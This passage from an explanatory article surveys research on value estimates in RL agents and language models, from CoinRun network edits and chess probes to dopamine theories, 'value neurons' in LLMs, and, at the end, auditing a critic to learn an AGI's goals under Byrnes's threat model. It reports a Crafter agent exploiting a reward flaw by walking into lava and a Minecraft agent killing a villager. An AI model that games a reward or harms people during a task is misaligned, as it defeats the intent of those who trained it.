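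This search works best for brief errors. When the estimate drops back from 98% to 95%, the prediction error is 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98, or about −3 percentage points, which is easy to spot. With the researchers' settings, an estimate that was 3 points too high at every step would shift the advantage by only about 0.06 points, except near the end of a level. So the search would probably miss a critic that was consistently wrong about some kind of level.

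The display also helped explain some of the agent's failures, which occurred in about one level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it steered towards the buzzsaw and could not avoid it when it reappeared. The researchers selected these examples by hand, so they don't show how often the display can explain a failure.

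### Testing an explanation by editing the network

If a channel really detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into them. Hilton and colleagues tested this by changing the weights of the next layer. Let v be the direction in the space of activations that corresponds to the buzzsaw pattern. They multiplied the weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing by itself. Multiplying by P removes whatever part of the activations lies along v and keeps the rest. Because each pattern was mostly one channel, this was nearly the same as disconnecting that channel. They made a separate edit for enemies moving left and tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent failed, by cause.

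| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw edit | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy edit | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made buzzsaw failures 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged, which is strong evidence that the label was right. The other edit also increased failures involving enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction during a level.

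The last row shows that the label was incomplete. The edit caused only about 39% of the increase in failures that making the buzzsaws invisible did, so the edited network could still detect many of them in some other way. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered.

The test also gives more evidence about the actor than about the critic, because crashes depend on the agent's actions and both outputs use the edited layer. The results therefore confirm what the channel detects and that the actor depends on it, but they don't show whether the display gave the right size for the channel's effect on the value estimate.

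### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found clear object detectors only in agents trained on many different levels. They proposed that a network develops interpretable features if and only if its training is varied enough in the relevant respect. CoinRun varies where objects appear, and the interpretable layer is the one that locates objects. An agent can memorise a few layouts, but it needs detectors that work anywhere to handle many.

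To test the idea, they trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features of each agent on whether each feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows their average results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
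|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so the difference did not show in their training success. One agent trained on 100 levels had a value estimate that rose smoothly through each level, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. The agent had apparently memorised how many steps were left.

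The judgements were subjective. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The researchers didn't know how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from the smoothness of the value estimates. They also stopped judging once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. Hilton and colleagues call the data mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven". In one of their experiments, adding variety to the game's graphics did not help a method that generates artificial images to show what a channel detects, which counts against a simple version of the hypothesis.

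If the hypothesis is right, networks with narrow training would be the hardest to inspect in an audit, and they are also the most likely to fail in new situations.

### Changing one thing at a time

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output, but explanations based on them can be persuasive without being true. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use these maps and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, then testing them by changing the game.

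*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) applied this kind of test to a critic. The PPO agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, for 10 billion steps. It earned 1 point the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond, and gained or lost 0.1 when its health rose or fell.

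The agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. Naderi and colleagues tested whether the critic's estimates reflected this or whether it had merely associated diamonds with reward, in which case a visible diamond would raise its estimate with or without the pickaxe. They took 3,483 states from just before the agent collected its first diamond and created four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The critic's estimate was highest for the version with both in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. In a similar test with iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%. When ripe and unripe plants were compared, the critic's estimate was higher for the ripe plant 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

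The tests also suggest that the critic uses the inventory as a shortcut for estimating how many rewards are left, since the agent has no memory. When the researchers swapped the inventories of an early and a late state from the same episode, both states got lower estimates with the later inventory in 89.1% of episodes. This shortcut can outweigh more relevant facts. With stone in view, the critic typically gave a lower estimate if the agent had a wood pickaxe, even though the agent needs one to collect stone. In normal play this may be reasonable, because an agent without a pickaxe can still earn the reward for making one. But if an agent had already earned that reward and then lost its pickaxe, the critic would probably overestimate its future reward.

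The critic's estimates also helped to explain why the agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava. Just before it did so, the estimate was negative in 72% of cases. Dying in lava carried no penalty, whereas losing a health point reduced the reward by 0.1 immediately and regaining it added 0.1 only later. At γ = 0.99, losing a health point and regaining it 20 steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰, or about −0.018. An agent with few achievements left could therefore do better by ending the episode. The fault was in the reward, and adding a penalty of 2 for dying stopped the behaviour.

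These tests cover one training run and check the order of the estimates, not their size. The diamond test also used only moments when the agent was about to collect a diamond, which it did in 35% of episodes. The critic may be less reliable when the diamond is far away.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

A network is easier to inspect when researchers know in advance what to look for. Chess is a good test case because people have already named many of its important concepts. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used these concepts to study DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

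The researchers trained probes to detect concepts such as king safety or a threat of checkmate from the network's activations. Each probe is a weighted sum of the 16,384 activations in one layer, trained with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The penalty keeps the probe simple, because a more powerful probe could compute the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. They trained most probes on 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on 30,000 others. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board and on random numbers.

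By the middle layers of the trained network, the probes explained more than 75% of the variation in the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, gives a position. Some of the remaining error reflected a difference between the programs. In 12 of the positions with the largest errors, the probe rated the position better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such captures because its search deals with them separately.

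A probe shows what information a layer contains, but not whether the value output uses it. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran a separate analysis that predicted the value output v from the concepts themselves:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here each c is the score for one concept, each w is its fitted weight and b is a constant. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). If the only concepts are the differences in the number of each type of piece, and a pawn has a weight of 0.1, the traditional piece values would give a knight 0.3 and a queen 0.9. The predicted value would then be tanh(0.3) = 0.29 for an extra knight and 0.72 for an extra queen.

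The fitted weights approached the traditional ratios during training. Among broader concepts, material (the strength of each side's pieces) began to predict the value output after about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000. Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik reached a similar conclusion from games between different versions of AlphaZero. He thought that it evaluated material only crudely at step 16,000 but solidly at step 32,000.

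McGrath and colleagues stress that all this evidence is correlational, so the network might use something that merely tends to accompany a concept. Changing the position can't easily rule this out, because chess concepts depend on each other. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, for example, removing the queen also puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids that problem, but it may put the network in a state that never occurs in play. The fitted formula also describes only typical positions from human games. A similar formula for KataGo could fit ordinary Go positions well without revealing that the network misjudges groups that form a loop.

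### When the network ignores its own estimate

A good value estimate inside a network doesn't guarantee a good decision. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied this in Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program based on AlphaZero's design. Its network has 15 layers and, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), about 109 million parameters.

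Sandmann and colleagues gave the network chess puzzles with one clearly winning move and read off the move it would have chosen after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first, but the final layers replaced it with another move. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's value output gave a higher chance of winning after the winning move than after the move the policy chose.

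The replacement moves were usually quieter and safer, while the correct move often began a sacrifice. To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, the researchers shifted the activations in one late layer so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the policy. This recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

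When Leela plays normally, a search uses both outputs and can correct the policy's mistake. An audit of the value output alone would have been misleading about how the policy plays without search. Luo and Pan (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, describe a similar gap in language-model agents. Finding a concept in a network also does not show how the network arrives at its answer. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how a network plans its moves in the box-pushing game Sokoban, and criticises earlier probing studies for not analysing the algorithm the network had learned.

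### Looking for value estimates where there is no critic

A policy without a critic might still compute something like a value to choose its actions. If so, an auditor could perhaps read that value from the activations. Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried this in *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, using PPO agents that played Pong and had separate actor and critic networks.

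The game is zero-sum, so if a position is worth 0.6 to one player, it is worth −0.6 to the other. They used this symmetry to train a probe without examples of correct values. They trained it to give opposite numbers for the two players' views of the same moment, with an extra term to stop it from always outputting zero.

This worked in the late layers of the critic but not in the actor. In the actor, the probe picked up which side of the screen the ball was on, or which way it was moving. Both features also reverse when the players swap views, so they meet the symmetry condition as well as a value estimate does. A probe trained to copy the critic's output succeeded in the actor's network, but that may only mean that the actor represents the ball's position, from which a probe can approximate the value. The test was also weak, because the critic's own estimates were nearly even until the ball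 had passed a player, and Dumas and colleagues did not measure the probes' accuracy.

In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for value estimates in much larger networks called vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies learn by imitating demonstrations, so they are not trained to predict success. The researchers trained linear probes on 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks. The probes' target rose towards 1 as the robot approached the goal in a successful attempt, and was always 0 in a failed one.

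For the policy Pi0.5, the best probe explained 74% of the variation in the targets on new attempts at familiar tasks. When the researchers compared moments from the same task and time step, so that the probes could not rely on either, the probes ranked the more promising moment higher about 92% of the time.

It is less clear that the policies themselves compute a value. Probes on CLIP and DINOv2, two image-recognition networks not trained to control robots, did almost as well (67% and 69%). Even a random transformation reached 56%. Much of the signal may therefore come from what is visible in the scene, such as whether the robot is holding the object. A true value estimate should also depend on the goal. When the researchers kept the image and changed the instruction, one probe scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7% of cases.

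*Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) found that probes for task progress worked better on a robot policy than on related models trained only on images and text. Learning to act seems to add some information about success, even if much of it was present before that training.

Zhang and colleagues also used their probe to help choose between actions. At each decision, Pi0.5 generated 16 short action sequences, and a simulator ran them all. On a plate-pushing task, the success rate rose from 26.7% with the policy's usual choice to 44.3% when the probe was used to help choose. However, choosing among the 16 at random gave 33.7%. The selection rule also used the simulator's rewards and gave priority to any sequence that completed the task, so the remaining gain can't all be attributed to the probe.

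The probes transferred poorly to unfamiliar tasks. On RobotWin, another set of simulated tasks, a probe explained 87% of the variation on familiar tasks. On new tasks it scored −0.85, where always predicting the average would score 0, so it would have misled anyone using it to monitor a robot on those tasks.

### Inspecting larger agents

The channels in the CoinRun network were unusually easy to label. In larger networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers now commonly train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies this to a robot policy, using 2,048 features with at most 64 active at once, and looks for features that accompany success or failure. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*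 (2026) adds a test similar to the CoinRun edits, holding a feature at a high level while the policy runs to see whether the policy uses it.

Such tests take many episodes in agents that act partly at random. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters, in *Interpretability in Action*. They once saw it pick up the wood it needed for a crafting table, drop the wood and go off to chop trees, and it took more than 500 further episodes for this to happen again. Disabling individual parts of the network changed the agent's actions only when it was already uncertain what to do.

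Jucys and colleagues made their most worrying discovery by placing a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and stopping it from moving away. The agent apparently mistook the villager for a tree trunk, and in about 30% of episodes it punched the villager to death. They thought of this test because image-recognition networks are known to rely on misleading visual cues. In ordinary episodes the agent walks to the nearest tree and starts chopping, and a correct explanation of that behaviour would not have revealed what it does to the villager.

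## Do brains and language models carry value and prediction-error signals?

Dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that closely resembles a prediction error, and researchers have reported similar signals inside language models. In both cases, finding a matching signal has been easier than showing what it does.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a light came on, and the monkey touched a lever and got a drop of fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell well below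 its usual rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

The prediction-error formula produces the same pattern. If the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting, and the monkey can't predict when the light will come on, then the value before the light is 0.

| Event | Reward | Value before | Value after | Prediction error | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
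| Light, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice, after training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No change |
| Missing juice, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Drop |

The theory also explains an older finding called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light before the food arrives, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The light already predicts the food, so there is no error to learn from.

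Dopamine activity does not fully match a prediction-error signal, because dopamine neurons also respond to new stimuli that have never led to a reward, although this response usually fades after a few presentations. To reproduce the well-timed drop in firing, Schultz and colleagues had to assume that the brain keeps a separate record of each moment since the light came on. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how it might do this.

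The 1997 model has a single prediction, the average future reward. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that the brain represents a spread of possible rewards, much as the critics in TQC do. Such a spread can arise if neurons differ in how strongly they weight good and bad surprises. Suppose a cue leads to either 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability. A neuron that weights both kinds of surprise equally learns to predict 5 drops. One that weights good surprises three times as heavily as bad ones settles at 7.5, because 3 × (10 − 7.5) = 7.5 − 0, and one with the opposite weighting settles at 2.5. A delivery of 6 drops is then a bad surprise for the neuron that predicts 7.5 and a good one for the neuron that predicts 2.5. Recordings from single neurons in mouse midbrains gave strong evidence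 for this kind of code.

### The causal-learning account

In 2022, Jeong and colleagues challenged the prediction-error theory, in which an animal learns how much reward follows a cue. In their account, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), the animal learns mainly by looking back from a reward to see whether a cue came before it more often than chance would explain. Dopamine, in this account, marks the events whose causes are worth learning.

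The two calculations can give different answers. Suppose juice always follows a light, and an experimenter then adds an equal number of juice deliveries without the light. Looking forward from the light, the chance of juice is still 100%, but looking back from a juice delivery, the chance that the light came before it is now only 50%.

Qian and colleagues tested the theories with extra rewards and found that the original association weakened more when these came without warning than when a second cue announced them. They argued that this favours a forward calculation, because the original cue precedes the same share of rewards in both cases. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) defends ANCCR by suggesting that animals may treat two cues that lead to the same reward as partly equivalent. If so, every reward in the announced condition still follows one of the two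 cues, which protects the original association. This is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the theory, and testing it would require measuring how far animals treat the cues alike.

ANCCR has also made successful predictions. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) reports an experiment in which mice heard a tone before receiving sugar water. Dopamine rose gradually towards the reward only when the wait between trials was short and the tone changed as the reward approached. This rise appeared on the first day after the researchers shortened the wait, as simulations of ANCCR had suggested. Dopamine also responded more strongly to the start of the tone when the wait was long. Prediction-error theories can explain this second result too, since a short wait raises the value of the moments before the tone and so reduces the prediction error when the tone begins.

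Researchers still disagree about whether the brain computes prediction errors. The prediction-error formula describes the classic recordings well, but a different learning rule can explain many of the same observations.

### A drug that adds to the error

Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whatever the user expected. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), modelled what would happen if the brain treated this extra dopamine as a prediction error. On taking the drug, the error is

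δ = max(γᵈ(R + V′) − V + D, D)

Here R is the drug's ordinary reward, V and V′ are the values of the states before and after taking it, d is the delay, and D is the extra dopamine.

With a natural reward, V rises until it matches the reward and the error disappears. With the drug, the error never falls below D, so V rises with every dose. Redish used R = 1 and D = 0.025 in one simulation. With those values, no discounting, no value after the dose and a learning rate of 0.1, V climbs quickly to about 1 and then grows by 0.0025 per dose. After another 1,000 doses, V is about 3.5, although the reward is still 1. This growth depends on the minimum error. If the drug only added 0.025 to the ordinary error, it would act like a slightly larger reward, and V would settle at 1.025.

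An offline agent's overestimates would shrink if it could try the overrated actions, but here each new experience makes the estimate worse.

The model fits several facts about addiction. The simulated user chooses the drug more often with experience, but a large enough alternative reward can still compete. Raising the cost reduces choices of a natural reward almost twice as steeply as choices of the drug. The model also predicts that an experienced user's dopamine will rise both at a cue for cocaine and at the cocaine itself, and Phillips and colleagues measured both rises in rats.

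If cocaine always produces a prediction error, a rat should learn about a second cue even when the first already predicts the drug, so blocking should not occur. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this other prediction of Redish's model in 2007 and found that blocking did occur. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit, because the brain adapts to drugs. When he made each dose reduce the effect of dopamine by 1%, the values stayed finite and the simulated behaviour was similar. The model also doesn't explain addictions that involve no drug, such as gambling.

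### Prediction errors in a language model's activations

Language models can improve at a simple game by reading a record of earlier attempts, without changes to their weights. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for prediction errors in Llama 3 70B while it played such a game. In each round, the model chose Left or Right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose again to earn points. Over 30 rounds it often found the best strategy. Its choices fitted Q-learning better than a rule based only on the immediate reward.

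The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each of the model's 80 blocks and compared every resulting feature with the prediction errors of a Q-learning program fitted to the model's choices. The best match, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58. This feature's activation jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the effects of the choices partway through. Setting it to zero lowered the model's score and made its choices less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature in block 34 that was least correlated with prediction errors did not make the model's choices less like Q-learning.

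In a second task, the model read the moves of Q-learning agents crossing a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. Features in later blocks correlated at 0.75 or more with the agents' prediction errors, and zeroing four of these features made the model's predictions clearly worse.

A third task, which involved no reward, showed that prediction errors in a language model need not concern reward. The model read a sequence of words produced by a random walk through a network of 15 nodes and had to predict the next word. One way to learn the structure of such a network is to estimate how often each node will come up in the future, and the prediction-error formula can train those estimates too. The best feature had a correlation of 0.60 with this error, whereas the highest correlation with simple surprise at the next word was 0.18. Zeroing the feature most closely related to the error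 reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

These results are good evidence that the features affect behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model runs the Q-learning algorithm. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and it was the highest of many that the researchers checked. The control feature may also have been nearly inactive, in which case zeroing it would have little effect regardless of what it represented. Zeroing an equally active feature unrelated to prediction errors would be a better comparison. Demircan and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for each task, so they did not show that the model uses one general error signal for all three.

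### A few units that predict success

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for signals about a different reward, the correctness of the model's own answer. They call the relevant units "value neurons" and "dopamine neurons". Each unit is one number in a layer's output activations, and the names refer only to a similarity in function.

The value probe is a small network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. At each token, it estimates the chance of success from the activations of one layer of the language model. It learns to match its own estimate at the next token or, at the end of the answer, the actual outcome. The main test used only the activations at the end of the question, before the model began its answer.

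To find out how many units the probe needed, the researchers ranked its inputs by the total size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a question the model will answer correctly gets a higher estimate than one it will answer wrongly (guessing gives 0.5). Removing 99% of the inputs barely changed the AUC. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 3,584 activations per layer, the remaining 1% is about 36 units. The result held for mathematics, science questions, programming and instruction following, and in several families of models.

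A few units were enough to match the full probe, but the full probe wasn't very accurate. Across four models and two benchmarks, the AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73 before the answer and was mostly above 0.8 at the end of it. The pruning test also doesn't show that the other 99% of units lack the same information. Training a new probe on only those units would test whether they do.

The dopamine probe estimates how much each paragraph of an answer changes the chance of success. For its training targets, the researchers sampled continuations from the end of each paragraph and calculated

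δ = γV(after the paragraph) − V(before the paragraph)

They kept only paragraphs where δ was above 0.3 or below −0.3, in both training and testing. A small set of units was again enough to match the full probe. In some examples, one unit in the fifth layer peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. But averaged over all layers of one model, the correlation between the probe's output and the sampled changes was only 0.28. The cutoff also excluded the small changes that make up most of an answer, which are the hardest for ordinary critics to follow.

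The probe was still useful for guiding a search. For each paragraph, the model wrote four candidates and the program kept the one with the highest predicted δ. Averaged over three models, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random and 67.3% when it used the model's own judgement of whether each candidate was correct. The probe used the best-performing layer, which may have inflated its advantage somewhat.

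### Value, or something reasoning needs?

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model uses its value units by setting the top 1% of them in a single layer to zero and measuring the model's accuracy on MATH500. The unmodified model scored 75.2%. For comparison, they also zeroed random units, the top units from a probe trained to predict the next token, and units chosen by Wanda, a method based on the size of both weights and activations.

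| Layer | Value units | Random units | Next-token units | Wanda units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Setting the value units in layer 2 to zero barely changed factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. The units clearly matter for solving mathematics problems, but they might do something essential other than represent value. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary.

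One confound they name is overlap with units that have unusually large activations. Language models usually rescale a layer's activations to a standard overall size before using them. Suppose one activation is 100 and 99 others are 1. The root mean square of all 100 is about 10, so rescaling turns each small activation into about 0.1. If someone sets the large one to zero, rescaling leaves each of the others at about 1, ten times as large as before. This would disrupt later layers even if the large activation carried no information about success.

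The researchers compared the value units with four groups of units or weights known to be unusually large or influential. Removing any one of these groups lowered MATH500 accuracy by at most 9.4 points, while removing the value units lowered it by 38.2. This is evidence against the confound, but they ran the comparison only in layer 2, where zeroing value units did the least damage. In layer 3, removing the Wanda units alone lowered accuracy by 27 points, so size evidently matters there.

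Another confound is that a probe trained on different sampled answers might pick different units, though the overlap between models makes this somewhat less of a concern. About 44% of the top 1% of units in Qwen-2.5-7B were also in the top 1% after reinforcement learning, far more than chance would produce. Reinforcement learning can't explain most of this overlap, so the units are probably not a critic created by that training. The overlap could also arise if the probe picked units with large activations and those units stayed the same between models. But the next-token probe should then pick them too, and its choices overlapped with the value units hardly more than chance would produce.

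Factual recall is also a poor control for reasoning because the answers are much shorter. Suppose the damage lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 96%. A one-step answer is hardly affected, but the chance of completing 30 steps without a mistake falls from 74% to 29%. Long factual answers would be a fairer comparison.

A better test would change the units' activity slightly instead of removing it. If the units represent value, raising their activity should make the model act as if success were more likely, for example by expressing more confidence or checking its work less, while its ability stays about the same. If they mainly support reasoning, changing their activity in either direction should cause more mistakes. Researchers could also train the model to get worse at one type of problem. A value estimate should then fall for those problems, whereas a measure of how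 difficult they look would stay the same.

*How's it going*, an account of research at New York University with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, describes an experiment closer to this test. The researchers trained language models to move through a maze of emoji, rewarding them for reaching one type and penalizing them for reaching another. They chose emoji with little emotional meaning, such as a ruler and a card index, and got similar results when they swapped the two. They then extracted a direction from the trained models' activations that separated rewarded moves from punished ones. Shifting activations along this direction changed the models' expressed confidence, their emotional tone, and how often they backtracked or refused requests. The same shifts also affected models that had never seen the maze, so the training seems to have used a direction that already existed.

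The direction also separated correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, which is better evidence of a signal about success than a drop in accuracy. But the direction affected tone and refusals too, so it may represent good and bad in general rather than value specifically. One of the researchers told a reader that he did not yet know whether it tracked the total reward of a whole path through the maze. A value estimate would also have to reflect rewards still to come.

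### Training a model with its own activations

Developers may not need a separate critic if a model's activations already contain a usable estimate of success. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called POISE, which uses a linear formula, or probe, to predict the model's average reward on a question. The probe reads activations from one layer at the end of the question and at the end of the reasoning, plus three measures of how uncertain the model was about its next tokens. It adds very little computation because the model already produces these activations during training.

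The prediction serves only as a baseline, so its errors don't bias the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with. A probe that reads the answer breaks this condition. Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for answers that look sound and 0.1 for answers that look doubtful. A correct answer then gets an advantage of 0.1 if it looks sound and 0.9 if it looks doubtful, so training would favour correct answers that look doubtful.

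POISE avoids this by sampling two answers to each question and using each answer's activations to calculate the baseline for the other. The two answers are independent given the question, so the baseline doesn't change the average update. On a mathematics test with Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 50.1%. Letting each answer supply its own baseline lowered the score to 40.7%. A version whose baseline used only the question scored 47.5%, and PPO with a separate critic scored 49.3%.

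Needing just two answers per question also leaves room for more questions in each batch. For a fixed baseline, the variance of an update based on N answers, with m answers per question, is

(w + mb) / N

Here w is the variation among answers to the same question, and b is the variation between questions. If w and b are equal, the variance is 9w/N with eight answers per question and 3w/N with two. A smaller group of answers lowers this variance but makes GRPO's baseline less reliable.

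POISE's gains were modest across a broader set of 17 benchmarks. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1% with POISE, 57.2% with PPO and 56.8% with DAPO, a method related to GRPO. A second model averaged 49.9%, 49.3% and 48.0%, respectively.

Choi and colleagues also compared the probe's predictions with those of a separately trained critic as large as the model itself. Across 20 combinations of four models, including one with 120 billion parameters, and five datasets, the probe had a smaller average error in 16 and a higher correlation with the sampled success rates in 18. But the critic saw only the question, while the probe also had information from an answer. Both were trained on 4,096 examples, which probably favours a small linear formula over an entire network. The comparison therefore shows that activations can provide value estimates with little computation, but not that these estimates are better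 than a well-trained critic's.

Much of the probe's information seems to come from the model's uncertainty. On mathematics problems, the full probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the sampled success rates. Average next-token uncertainty reached 0.78 by itself, while the activations at the end of the question reached only 0.57. A model can be uncertain about its next token because a problem is hard, without separately representing expected reward.

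### Internal and stated confidence

Prompting a model to rate its own confidence is a simpler way to estimate how likely it is to succeed. Xu and colleagues prompted four small models, with about 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, to give a rating from 0 to 1 without solving the question. They compared these ratings with the value units and three other predictors, including a linear probe that Cencerrado and colleagues introduced in 2025.

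| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value units | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the whole layer | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 |

On average, stated confidence was barely better than guessing, but its accuracy varied a good deal. Llama-3.1-8B's ratings on mathematics were as good as its value units (both 0.69). Phi-3.5-mini's ratings on science questions scored 0.29, so it tended to give higher ratings to questions it would get wrong.

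The value units' lead over question length is small, and question length did better on both benchmarks for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Some of the information the probe uses may therefore be visible in the question itself. The researchers also reported the value units' score at the best pruning level, which could have raised it slightly. A probe trained on MATH500 scored 0.69 on easier mathematics problems from another dataset, compared with 0.66 for question length and 0.64 for stated confidence.

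The probe learned from many examples of right and wrong answers, but the models received no training or feedback on their ratings, so the comparison doesn't show that the models had accurate estimates of their chances of being right and misreported them. A fairer test would use the same examples to train the models to report their confidence. If the probe still did better, that would be stronger evidence that the activations contain information the models can't report.

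In the maze research, the direction associated with reward still separated correct from incorrect answers among those given with similar confidence. This suggests that activations contain some information about correctness that the confidence measure misses.

AUC measures only whether the estimates are in the right order. A probe that gave 0.51 to every question the model would get right and 0.50 to every other would have a perfect AUC but would be useless to someone who needed the actual chance of failure.

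## Could auditing the critic tell us what an AI wants?

Some agents plan by predicting the results of several courses of action and taking the one whose result their critic scores highest. An auditor who could read such a critic might learn, before the agent acts, which outcomes it will pursue. Here, saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means only that its plans reliably steer towards it, not that it has feelings about it. For this kind of audit to work, the agent must have a critic, the critic must govern its behaviour, people must be able to read the critic, and the reading must hold in situations unlike those in training.

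### Why the critic might hold the goals

In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a design for artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). A world model predicts what will happen, a planner proposes plans, and a critic scores the predicted results. A separate piece of code, the reward function, computes the rewards that train the critic. Byrnes considers it likely that AGI will be built this way because the design extends MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, and because he thinks the human brain works similarly.

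While the agent is planning, there are no outcomes yet for the reward function to score, so the agent relies on the critic. Suppose the critic gives a high score to inventing a better microscope, and the planner finds that this requires a smaller laser. The critic must then learn to score the smaller laser highly too, or the agent will have no reason to work on it. In this design, the agent's goals are whatever the critic scores highly. Aligning the agent therefore means getting the critic right, so an audit should start with the critic.

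### What would a correct critic be?

Byrnes originally wrote that the critic was bound to differ from the reward function, partly because the two take different inputs. A reward function might depend only on whether someone is pressing a button. The critic scores concepts in the world model, including ones that a reward function could hardly evaluate, such as the idea that the universe is infinite.

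A commenter replied that the critic should be compared with the solution to the planning problem set by the reward function and the world, which the Bellman equation describes, and not with the reward function itself. The commenter's example was an agent that earns reward for being high up. If the reward each second is the agent's height in metres and γ = 0.9, the top of a 3-metre slide has a value of 3, because the agent gets 3 now and nothing once it reaches the bottom. A 1-metre platform where the agent can stay has a value of 10, because it gets 1 every second. A correct critic should therefore score the platform higher, although the slide gives more reward at that moment. Byrnes accepted the point and changed his text to compare the critic with the sum of the rewards.

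His main claim survives this correction, because the critic can also miss the better standard. Byrnes gives several reasons:

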